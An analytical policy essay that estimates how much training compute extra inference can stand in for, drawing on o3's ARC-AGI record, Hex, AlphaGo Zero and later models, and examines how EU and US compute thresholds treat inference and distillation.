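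A model performs about two FLOP for every weight it uses to write a token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each token.

OpenAI's four o3 runs on ARC-AGI used 15.3 billion tokens. If o3 had 200 billion active weights, each token took 4 × 10^11 FLOP and the four runs took 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.06% of the EU's training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

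OpenAI has not published o3's size, but GPT-4o is a reasonable stand-in because the two models have nearly identical pretraining losses, which suggests that they share the same or similar pretraining. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates from GPT-4o's speed and price that it has about 200 billion weights in total, give or take a factor of two. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* takes the top of that range, 400 billion, and assumes that a quarter are active. Using the resulting 100 billion active weights halves the estimate for the o3 runs.

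| Active weights | FLOP per token | Four o3 runs | Share of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 × 10^10 | 1 × 10^21 | 0.01% |
| 100 billion (GPT-4o, estimated) | 2 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^21 | 0.03% |
| 200 billion | 4 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^21 | 0.06% |
| 1 trillion (the earlier hypothetical model) | 2 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^22 | 0.3% |

These figures leave out attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to earlier text. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* gives the extra FLOP per token as twice the number of layers, times the width of the attention output, times the text length. For a model assumed to have 100 layers and a width of 10,000, writing 56,000 tokens per sample, as o3 did, would add an average of 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, or about 28% of the GPT-4o figure.

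Counting FLOP also understates how long inference occupies the chips. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach about 10% of their rated speed in inference, compared with 30–50% in training, because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. In chip time, the o3 runs would therefore come to 0.09–0.15% of a 10^25 FLOP training run.

At 10% of rated speed, the four runs would need about 8,600 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. That would cost roughly $17,000 at the rental price of $2 an hour that Epoch AI uses, while the same tokens cost $1.2 million at ARC Prize's current price. o3 may have been larger than GPT-4o or harder to run, but even if this estimate is ten times too low, computing costs would not explain most of the price, so dollar figures are a poor guide to how much compute a record took.

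Ordinary use takes far more compute than these runs did. When Epoch AI made its estimate, ChatGPT's users were sending a billion messages a day. At 10^14 FLOP per message, that is 10^23 FLOP a day, about 30 times what the four o3 runs used. At that rate, the total would reach 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days.

### Rates of exchange

Suppose a model's score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in training compute and by c points for every tenfold increase in inference compute. Multiplying inference compute by ten then raises the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(c/b). If b is 10 and c is 7, that factor is 10^0.7, or about five. The factor is constant only while the score rises linearly with the logarithm of each kind of compute.

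In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the rate at which inference compute can replace training compute under unusually controlled conditions. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The networks used AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before choosing one. The size of the search can change after training without changing the weights, so Jones could vary inference separately, from 1 to 512 positions per move.

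On the largest board, ten times more training let a player reach the same strength with about 15 times less search. Equivalently, ten times more search replaced about seven times more training. More training could reduce the search only until it covered a single position. Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve that flattened at both ends.

Jones was surprised that scaling up a tiny amount of search could replace scaling up a far larger training run. The substitution probably works because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

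For language models, the rate at which inference compute can replace training compute depends on the technique. In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI compared five techniques for trading one for the other, including repeated sampling and chains of thought. Their rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats, is that each technique can cut one kind of compute about tenfold by increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. They estimated that repeated sampling could match AlphaCode with a tenth of its training compute and about 30 times its inference compute.

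The range is much wider when software can check answers with little compute, as with formal proofs. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could then cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 by using a million times more inference compute. For other tasks, they expected combinations of techniques to cut training compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most.

Ord summarises this research as a rate of three to ten times more pretraining for every tenfold increase in inference, often followed by a plateau after a few more tenfold increases. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, turns it into a rule of thumb:

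effective training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

The most recent measurement is in Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), which groups public test results by each model's estimated training compute. To score 70% on a set of GPQA's science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. The paper describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but its token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

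Both figures are close to the older estimates but rest on thin data. Most of the training figures are outside estimates, and the comparison does not control for release date, so part of the larger models' advantage may come from newer training methods. It also counts tokens rather than FLOP, and larger models usually use more FLOP per token. If the larger models had about three times as many active weights, 14 times more tokens from the smaller models would mean only about five times more FLOP.

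*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* gives a reason to expect accuracy to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of inference compute. It treats answering a question as a partly random walk through a network of skills the model learned in training, which produces the straight line under simplified assumptions. The best way to use inference compute varies with the task's difficulty and the model's ability, so a rate for one task and model may not carry over to others.

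### Two conversions

Ord's main example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like a model trained with 10^27. His rule of thumb gives 10^24 × 10,000^0.7, or about 6 × 10^26, which he rounds up to 10^27. The model's training compute is a tenth of the EU threshold, but it performs like a model trained with 100 times the threshold. Ruiloba Portilla examined the example for a programme at MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

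The same arithmetic applies to o3, which used 172 times as much compute with 1,024 samples as with 6. The table gives both conversions at each published rate.

| Source of the rate | Training that 10 times more inference replaces | Ord's 10^24 FLOP model with 10,000 times more inference | o3 with 172 times more inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's range, low end | 3 times | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 12 times more training |
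| Ord's rule of thumb | 5 times | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | 37 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate | 5 times | 7 × 10^26 FLOP | 40 times |
| Jones on Hex | 7 times | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 80 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | 7 times | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 85 times |
| Ord's range, high end | 10 times | 10^28 FLOP | 172 times |

The results for Ord's example vary by a factor of more than 100. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that his findings slightly weaken Ord's worry. His evidence that the gains from inference level off does weaken it, but his exchange rate does not, because it gives at least as large a training-compute equivalent as Ord's own rule.

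A naive estimate is that o3's extra samples were equivalent to a training run 12 to 172 times larger. If o3 took, for illustration, 10^25 FLOP to train, the equivalent run would take 1.2 × 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP. The 1,024-sample inference run on the semi-private puzzles used only about 10^21 FLOP.

The gap is so large because the extra inference improved o3's answers to just 100 puzzles, whereas a larger training run would have improved its answers to everyone's questions. Ord's example shows when a larger training run becomes the better use of compute. Under a common recipe, a developer trains a model on 20 tokens per weight, using six FLOP per weight per token. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP then has about 90 billion weights, and one trained with 10^27 FLOP has about 2.9 trillion.

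The larger model uses 6 × 10^15 FLOP to produce a 1,000-token answer. The smaller one uses 2 × 10^18 FLOP, about 300 times as much, if it spends 10,000 times its usual amount. After roughly 550 million answers, the extra inference would use up the 10^27 FLOP saved on training. A service as busy as ChatGPT would produce that many answers in less than a day, but someone who wants a few hundred would never reach that number. Substituting inference for training is therefore most attractive for small numbers of valuable tasks.

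### Why the equivalents break down

All these conversions assume that each further increase in inference yields gains at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* warns that inference can replace training compute only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among models from every period he examined, and for most periods the run that used the most tokens did not get the highest score.

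Repeated sampling shows how inaccurate a conversion from inference to training compute can be past that point. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, reports that the share of problems solved by at least one sample often rises steadily as the number of samples grows 10,000-fold. The accuracy of the submitted answers can still stall. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained less than a point on MATH when the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000. By Ord's range, that hundredfold increase would be equivalent to a training run 9 to 100 times larger.

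Ord acknowledges the plateaus but replies that companies are learning to spend more before reaching them. He notes that o3 used 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. But those are two different models, so the comparison doesn't show that either could benefit from a 10,000-fold increase. With the weights held fixed, the largest increase in ARC Prize's o3 results is a 172-fold increase in samples. Ruiloba Portilla's data support Ord's more general point, since the number of tokens that models can use before their scores stop rising has grown over time on most of the tests he studied.

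The amount of training compute that inference can replace also varies by task. Among OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b took about nine times more training compute than gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times faster with additional tokens than the smaller model's, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more per token.

Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder benchmarks. This is evidence against his conclusion that inference substitutes for training most effectively on hard, long tasks. If larger models gain more from each extra token on those tasks, a small model falls further behind when both use more tokens, so extra inference works best in addition to a larger training run and is a poor replacement for one.

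Extra inference can be almost useless on factual questions. o4-mini's accuracy barely changed when it used eight times as many reasoning tokens, though by Ord's range that increase would be equivalent to three to eight times more training. More pretraining might well have helped, because it could have taught the model the missing facts.

ARC-AGI has the opposite problem. Larger models had barely raised scores on it in four years, while o3's extra samples added nearly 12 points. If pretraining adds almost nothing, b is close to zero and the equivalent training run becomes implausibly large. A regulator who took the result literally would conclude from a dozen more solved puzzles that o3 matched a model far beyond any in existence.

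The rate for converting inference into RL compute is very different. Ord estimated it from the slopes of OpenAI's two o1 charts, assuming each compute axis covered roughly a hundredfold increase. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a hundred times more inference raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so Ord calculated that matching that gain from inference would take 10,000 times more RL.

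At that rate, o3's 172-fold increase in inference compute would equal about 30,000 times more RL compute, compared with at most 172 times more pretraining compute. Epoch AI considers the RL estimate shaky because it rests on a few points from charts without numbers. Developers have probably also made RL much more efficient since o1. In one study at a far smaller scale, a newer RL method raised scores more than twice as much as an older one for the same increase in compute.

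Epoch AI also points out that RL lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference. No conversion rate between inference and training compute applies to those tasks, but the formula would assign a large training equivalent to a model that used 10,000 times more inference and failed.

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can also gain very different amounts from inference. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies how to design a model whose owner plans to draw many samples. With 140 billion FLOP per token position, a model with 70 billion weights can write one sample, while a model with 700 million weights can write a hundred. The smaller model can also process a hundred times more text in training for the same compute.

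Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 small models and found that if a model will be sampled heavily, it is better to make it much smaller than the usual recipe recommends and train it on far more text. They confirmed this by training such models. Their formulas count a question as solved if any sample is right, so they don't account for the difficulty of choosing among the samples. All the models had fewer than a billion weights, so the projections up to 10^25 FLOP are speculative.

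Companies already build models this way to make inference cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the number of active weights in new models has halved about every 15 months relative to the usual recipe. Training compute is therefore becoming a weaker guide to what a model costs to run and how many samples someone can afford to draw from it.

### Rough equivalents for particular tasks

A defender of compute equivalents could reply that regulators do not need one rate for every task. They worry mostly about a few abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons, and a rough figure for each might be enough to decide which models deserve a closer look.

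AISI's cybersecurity tests show what such a figure might look like. Using twenty times more tokens made time horizons six or seven times as long. With the same token budget, the best models' horizons were about three times as long as a weaker model's, so if the gains are steady between the smaller and larger budgets, the weaker model could catch up by using about six times more tokens. This estimate comes from comparing two particular models on a task that matters, so it doesn't rely on uncertain figures for training compute or assume that all tasks behave alike.

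A regulator who has tested the weaker model at the larger inference budget already knows how well it performs there, so converting the result into training FLOP adds nothing. The conversion is useful mainly before testing, when an evaluator has to choose which models to test and how much to spend on them.

For training compute thresholds, the most training compute that inference can replace matters more than the average rate at which it does so. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla think these thresholds remain useful, partly because models with more training compute tend to score higher when given the same amount of inference compute. But a person who wants a few dangerous answers can use far more inference compute on a small model than most users do on a big one.

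Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that inference can replace a factor of 1,000 in training compute on tasks whose answers are easy to check. If so, a regulator worried about what a 10^25 FLOP model can do on such tasks would also have to consider models trained with as little as 10^22 FLOP. That range includes gpt-oss-20b, which took an estimated 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train and which anyone can download.

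## What a demonstration changes afterwards

A training-compute equivalent describes a record on the day someone sets it. The following months matter more for a rule of restraint, because the demonstration may let people do things they could not have done without it, or lead them to try things they would not have tried. There is a reasonable argument that it does neither.

### The case that nothing advanced

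Suppose a lab finishes training a model in June, and in December spends a thousand times the usual amount running it on some puzzles. The weights, which determine how likely the model is to give any particular answer, haven't changed, so the extra money only buys more samples of answers the model could already have given. On this view, the December run measured an advance in the frontier that the lab had already made in June.

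In July 2026, for example, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The company had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, did badly on ARC Prize's turn-based games. The model's score tripled when researchers let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. They changed the software around the model and did no further training. Sol solved all six levels of one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

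Most people can use a newly demonstrated ability only when it becomes cheap, and by then the lab has usually trained another model. At ARC Prize's current price, the o3 preview's 87.5% score cost $4,560 per puzzle, against about $5 for a person. The supply of chips is also limited. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A developer able to run a million copies of o3 at 6 samples per puzzle could run only about 5,800 copies at 1,024 samples.

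"Already in the weights" is too loose a test of ability. The small model Gemma-2B solved 7% of a set of contest programming problems when researchers gave it 10,000 attempts at each. With unlimited attempts and a perfect checker, any model that gives every token some small probability would eventually write out a proof of the Navier–Stokes result, and nobody would call that an ability of Gemma-2B. A claim about ability therefore needs to specify a budget and a way of recognising the right answer. A costly demonstration extends the range of budgets at which somebody has shown the ability. OpenAI's puzzlement over Sol is also evidence that a developer may not know what its own weights can do until it tries.

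A high price is no reason to discount an answer that only needs to be found once. The Navier–Stokes proof cost perhaps $6.5 million in tokens, and anyone can now read it for free.

The answers to ARC-AGI's hundred coloured-grid puzzles have no use after the test, so if o3's record mattered, it was because of what it foreshadowed or led to.

### The price of o3's score

When ARC Prize published the record in December 2024, it predicted that cost-performance would improve "quite dramatically over the next few months and years". A year later it verified a score of 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per puzzle. ARC Prize called this a roughly 390-fold improvement in efficiency, in an announcement that Willison quotes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives the same figure and describes the model as the first to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-1.

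The other prices below come from The Decoder and from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| By mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |

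The cost of matching o3's score fell by a factor of about 6,800 in roughly a year and a half, and probably by nearly that much within the first year. The standard version of GPT-5.2 scored 86.2%, barely below the o3 preview, and its tokens cost a twelfth as much as the Pro version's. If it used as many tokens per puzzle as the Pro version, it cost about $1 per puzzle.

The 390-fold figure depends on the price ARC Prize assumed for o3's tokens, since nobody could buy the preview. The fall is about 290-fold at the o1 price ARC Prize used first, and about 2,900-fold at the o1-pro price it used next. ARC Prize's policy is to count retail prices rather than what a provider spends to serve the model, so a change in OpenAI's profit margin would look like a change in efficiency.

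The cost per puzzle fell because GPT-5.2 Pro used far fewer tokens than the o3 preview, not because tokens became cheaper. GPT-5.2 Pro's output costs $168 per million tokens, about twice the $80 that ARC Prize assumes for the o3 preview. At that price, $11.64 buys at most 69,000 output tokens per puzzle, whereas the o3 preview used 57 million, over 800 times as many. Each of the preview's samples was about 56,000 tokens long, so GPT-5.2 Pro used roughly one sample's worth of tokens to do what the preview had needed 1,024 samples to do.

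OpenAI may run parallel attempts inside the Pro version and bill for only some of the tokens, which would explain why each billed token costs twelve times as much as one from the standard version. Even if unbilled tokens account for the whole price difference, the Pro version would have used about 830,000 tokens per puzzle, roughly one-seventieth of what the preview used.

Companies sometimes cut a model's price without retraining it. OpenAI reduced the price of the released o3 by 80% in June 2025 and said the model was unchanged. A similar cut to GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026 is harder to interpret. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI credited the larger GPT-5.6 Sol with making the models cheaper to run, partly by finding computations that could be done in advance or skipped. But Willison gives the resulting saving in serving costs as 20%, which is too small to explain an 80% price cut. ARC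 Prize lists a new version of Luna on the day of the cut, so the model may have changed as well.

An 80% cut accounts for a factor of five in the fall in the price of o3's score. The rest must have come mostly from new models that needed fewer attempts, which means new training. According to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, OpenAI said GPT-5.2 included improvements to pretraining. The pretraining losses OpenAI later published barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the later stages of training probably contributed more.

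So defenders of training-run rules can reasonably reply that the cheap model came from a training run that a regulator could have examined. The o3 showcase may also have played no part in the fall in cost. xAI's Grok 4 had reached about 68% for around $1 by August 2025, and the cost of Anthropic's models fell in the same way, but there is no sign that either company used the o3 preview's output. The o3 record therefore looks more like an early sign that this ability would become cheap than a cause of it.

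The demonstration was a very good forecast, at least on ARC-AGI-1, though that benchmark may make it look better than it was. Chollet and colleagues argue that current models' reasoning remains tied to what they learned in training, and that this has produced new kinds of contamination even when the test puzzles stay private. Some of the fall in price may therefore reflect models becoming familiar with this style of puzzle, and a lab shouldn't expect every $4,560 result to cost a dollar a year later.

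### How AlphaGo Zero turned search into skill

Expensive inference can cause a later advance more directly if the developer trains a model on the output. The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind published in 2017, which Ord uses to explain iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means using more inference to get better answers from a model. Distillation means training a model to give those answers without the extra inference.

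AlphaGo Zero began with a neural network whose weights were random. Given a board position, the network produced a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of each player's chance of winning, both of which were useless at first.

DeepMind strengthened this network by adding a search. Before each move, the program looked ahead through possible sequences of moves, calling the network thousands of times to decide which sequences to explore and how good the resulting positions were. Two copies of the program then played 25,000 games against each other. The search chose better moves than the network alone would have, but it used thousands of times as much computation.

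For the distillation step, DeepMind trained the network on those games, adjusting its move probabilities towards the moves the search had preferred and its win estimates towards the actual results. Without search, the new network was a little better than the old one. Searching with it also produced stronger play, so the next batch of games supplied better training data. Ord calculates from the total of 29 million games that DeepMind must have repeated this loop about 1,160 times.

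After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. Training levelled off after 40 days. These are the final ratings on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss:

| Player | Estimated Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
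| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| Best human players | low 3,000s |

The network could now play at a professional level without search, and it had learned entirely from games that versions of itself had played using search. In the first day and a half, it had needed a search with thousands of network calls per move to reach a rating of 3,055. By the end, it needed only one call. This is a smaller version of what happened with o3's price, except that here the compute-heavy runs demonstrably produced the skill that later needed little compute.

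Distillation captured only part of the benefit, though, and the strongest play still needed heavy inference. The finished program rated 2,130 Elo points higher with search than without it, which implies odds of about 200,000 to one between the two versions, if the scale holds over so large a difference. Even against AlphaGo Lee, the network without search would win only about one game in fifty.

### Training language models on expensive output

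The same loop could in principle work for language models. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and software can check the answer, the developer can pay for about 1,000 attempts, keep the correct one, and train the model on it along with many others like it. If this training raises the success rate on similar problems to one in ten, later users need about ten attempts per problem. The developer pays for the heavy inference once and can then run the improved model on problems that were previously out of reach.

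Picking which results to train on is easy in Go, because the rules determine who won. For language models, the closest equivalents are proof checkers and thorough program tests. A developer with only a reward model to pick them would also train on that model's mistakes, and repeating the process could compound them.

In the full, more ambitious version of the idea, Ord imagines starting with a model like GPT-4o, amplifying it into something like o1, and then training a successor to answer as well without the long reasoning. The successor would become the starting point for another round. In an October 2025 report, Ord cautions that the gains might level off quickly, each round might need a bigger model, or the engineering might take years. Ord also notes that no lab had yet been seen to make the method work for language models.

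Labs' public work has been more modest. The most relevant case would be OpenAI's reported training of o3 on many runs of o1, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. DeepSeek openly trained smaller models on the output of its R1 reasoning model, and s1 got a large improvement from 1,000 pieces of reasoning written by a Google model. Both projects moved an ability into cheaper weights, but unlike AlphaGo Zero, they didn't remove the need for inference, since the smaller models still reason at length before answering.

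SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, comes closer to the loop. It searches for programs that solve ARC puzzles, then trains the language model on the record of its own searches, so that the next search starts from a better model. Chollet and colleagues, who gave it second place in their 2025 paper awards, credit it with improving open-source performance on ARC-AGI-1 "by up to 52%", but that figure is more likely the share of public puzzles that its best version solved. Either way, SOAR is a small open-source system that solves one kind of puzzle.

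Ordinary RL also works somewhat like this, and developers have done a great deal of it since 2024, so they already routinely use heavy inference to update models' weights. It remains unproven that language models can keep improving this way over many rounds, with each round of expensive answers producing a model that can generate much better ones.

A published record provides very little training data by itself. o3's answers to 100 private puzzles are a tiny set of examples. Collecting 100,000 solved problems at the same 57 million tokens each would require generating 5.7 trillion tokens. At the 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token estimated for a model like GPT-4o, that is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 11% of the EU's training threshold, whether or not the law counts it as training. The 6-sample setting would take about 170 times less compute, and o3 still solved three-quarters of the puzzles with it.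 A sensible lab would use that setting wherever it could and save the high-compute one for problems that nothing else solves.

The best reply to the worry about training is that a lab can produce training data without a public demonstration. It can run its model heavily in private, on problems chosen for that purpose, and publish nothing. A demonstration is at most evidence that the lab has the means to produce such data.

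### What rivals learned

Publishing a record result matters for rivals because they can learn from it that an approach works before they know how to reproduce it. The months after o1 may be an example. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 but did not publish its training method. It also kept the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November, and Alibaba and Google released theirs before the end of the year. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the full R1 model, including its weights, and described how it had trained the model.

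Some of this work was plainly a response to o1. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek credits OpenAI's o1 models with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought, and uses o1 as its main comparison. Muennighoff and colleagues open their s1 paper by saying that OpenAI had not disclosed its methods, which led to many replication efforts. Those efforts had a result to aim for only because OpenAI had already demonstrated it.

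Ten weeks is very short for a lab to begin from nothing, which makes it hard to credit o1 with starting all of this work. DeepSeek had published the RL algorithm that it later used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had hinted at research on search guided by a language model in a June 2023 interview, which ARC Prize recalled when it speculated about how o3 worked. The labs also had a common reason to change direction. Ord cites reports from late 2024 that several of them were getting disappointing results from larger pretraining runs, which would have pushed them towards RL and inference at about the same time.

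Independent discovery is also common in this field. Ord points out that Anthony and colleagues, and separately Paul Christiano, came up with iterated distillation in 2017, the same year DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. So o1 probably brought rivals' reasoning models forward by some months, by showing which of several research directions deserved the most compute. There is little evidence that it gave them a new idea.

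All of that concerns o1, which was a product. The evidence is thinner for the expensive o3 demonstration. R1 came out only a month later, far too soon to be a response, and scored about 16% on ARC-AGI-1 in ARC Prize's testing, below even o1's lowest setting. Eight months after the demonstration, Grok 4 and GPT-5 still scored around 20 points below the o3 preview's 87.5%, so if competitors had learned from the demonstration how to reach that score, they were slow to do it.

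A cheap product release would not have shown that o3's score was still rising at 1,024 samples. ARC Prize concluded from this that performance on novel puzzles improves with compute "at least up to this level", which would be useful to a competitor deciding whether to buy more chips for inference. The record also made the benchmark more attractive. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores in their model documentation during 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues, though these companies report many benchmarks and might have added this one anyway.

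Competitors caught up much faster in 2026. ARC Prize lists GPT-6 at 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 on 2 September. Google's newest entry at the time, a smaller model, scored 35%, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.5% on 13 October. Six weeks is hardly enough to plan and train a frontier model, so Google must have had Argon well under way. It could easily have copied the software in that time, though, because OpenAI had described the two helpful settings in July. Advice of this kind spreads quickly because an engineer can follow it in a few days without a training run.

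### Time to prepare

The publicity that helps competitors may also help governments and safety researchers. When progress came from larger pretraining runs, the first system to match people at some job might well have cost much less to run than their wages, so a company could have deployed it everywhere at once. If progress comes from inference, the first such system may cost more than the people it could replace. Ord argues that this would give researchers time to study the system, and officials time to see it working, before it had large effects.

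In December 2024, the o3 preview's score on ARC-AGI-1 cost far more than paying a person to do the same tasks. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 could probably match that score for less than a person would cost. That interval of about a year is long enough to commission tests or draft a rule, but seldom long enough to pass a law.

Whether anyone can use the time depends on access, which was mixed for o3. ARC Prize published the model's attempts from the high-compute run, pointed to the 9% of public puzzles o3 had failed, and asked the public to work out why. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to o3. But it never sold the preview version that had set the record, so outsiders could study only that version's published answers and, later, the different o3 that OpenAI released.

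The warning is also least useful for the dangers that most require it, because someone who wants one working cyberattack doesn't have to wait for the price to fall, and the first expensive success may itself do the harm. A wealthy company or a government can similarly use an ability years before most people can afford it. Ord notes that OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the version of its models that used the most inference.

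Ord's other scenario is worse for outsiders. If labs put the extra inference into training and keep the resulting models internal, the models could become much more capable without outsiders knowing, and their eventual release would come as more of a shock. Discouraging publication could push labs towards this secrecy. A lab that keeps an expensive run secret can still train on the output and build the cheap version later. The secrecy denies the public the year's notice, while keeping from competitors only a hint that they may not have needed.

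## How existing rules treat inference spending

Most legal duties on frontier developers are based on a count of training compute, so whether a rule covers an expensive inference run depends on what the count includes. In Europe, some inference counts if the developer uses the output for training. AI companies have also made voluntary promises of restraint, but these mostly cover launches and new pretraining runs, and a lab can set a record through heavy inference spending without doing either.

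### What counts towards the EU threshold

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A model qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Regulators presume that a model above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP qualifies, and a developer who disagrees has to make the case. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities.

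The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before deployment. RL counts because it updates the weights. Generating private training data also counts, including answers the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

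| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and RL | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including rejected samples | Yes |
| Generating training data that anyone can access | No |
| Testing a model | No |
| Experiments that only teach researchers something | No |
| Training the larger model from which another is distilled | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
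| Answering customers' requests | No |

The last row follows from the limit to work done before deployment, and the guidelines give the others directly.

OpenAI's runs of o3 on ARC-AGI were tests, so none of their 15.3 billion tokens would count toward the compute threshold. If OpenAI had kept the answers private and trained a successor on them, the compute for every attempt would count, including the rejected ones. A developer who trained on 100,000 problems solved at the expensive o3 setting would use about 11% of the threshold, but could apparently exclude this compute by publishing the data. The Commission exempts public data because it may be indistinguishable from everything else on the internet. That makes sense for other people's data, but it is an odd reason to exempt data the developer generated itself.

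The exemption for experiments already looks dated. It covers compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". If AI agents discover a better training method and apply it with no person in between, no human has learnt the lesson, so the agents' compute would seem to count under the general rule. The guidelines don't address this case. For a lab that uses AI heavily in its own research, such compute could become a large part of the total.

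The Commission also defines a single model broadly. A model begins with its large pretraining run and includes whatever the same developer builds on that run. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical pretraining losses. If they came from one pretraining run, EU law would treat them as one model, and the compute for all their later training would count toward one total. Developers have to estimate this total before pretraining starts and monitor it for as long as the model exists. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold.

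Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for models above the training-compute threshold requires developers to account for inference compute. The developer of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore consider what the model can do with a large inference budget. If training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer has no such duty unless the Commission designates the model, however well it performs with ten thousand samples.

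An expensive record might help competitors avoid these duties. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission judges this against a level it expects to rise over time. The guidelines don't specify how much inference a capability may need and still count as "recorded" in a model. If a score that costs $4,560 per puzzle counts, each such record raises the level, making it easier for competitors to argue that their models fall below it.

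### The American thresholds

The United States has no federal equivalent. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order's reporting duty applied when ARC Prize announced o3's record in December 2024, but it concerned training and would not have covered the test runs. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025.

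California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same number. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material changes by the developer. The definition doesn't mention generating training data, so the same model could have a smaller official total in California than in Europe. The heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained such a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model they release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

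Under SB 53, giving outsiders access to a model mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so a test like the one ARC Prize ran on the o3 preview would not require a release report. Large developers must send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. This requirement could cover a large team of agents inside a lab, but only if the agents run on a model above the law's threshold. The company would have to report the risk but would not have to limit the run.

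New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost of over $5 million. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law closer to California's, with the same $500 million revenue test, but companies get only 72 hours to report an incident. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. It probably counts compute in the same way. None of these laws appears to make a duty depend on how much anyone spends running a finished model.

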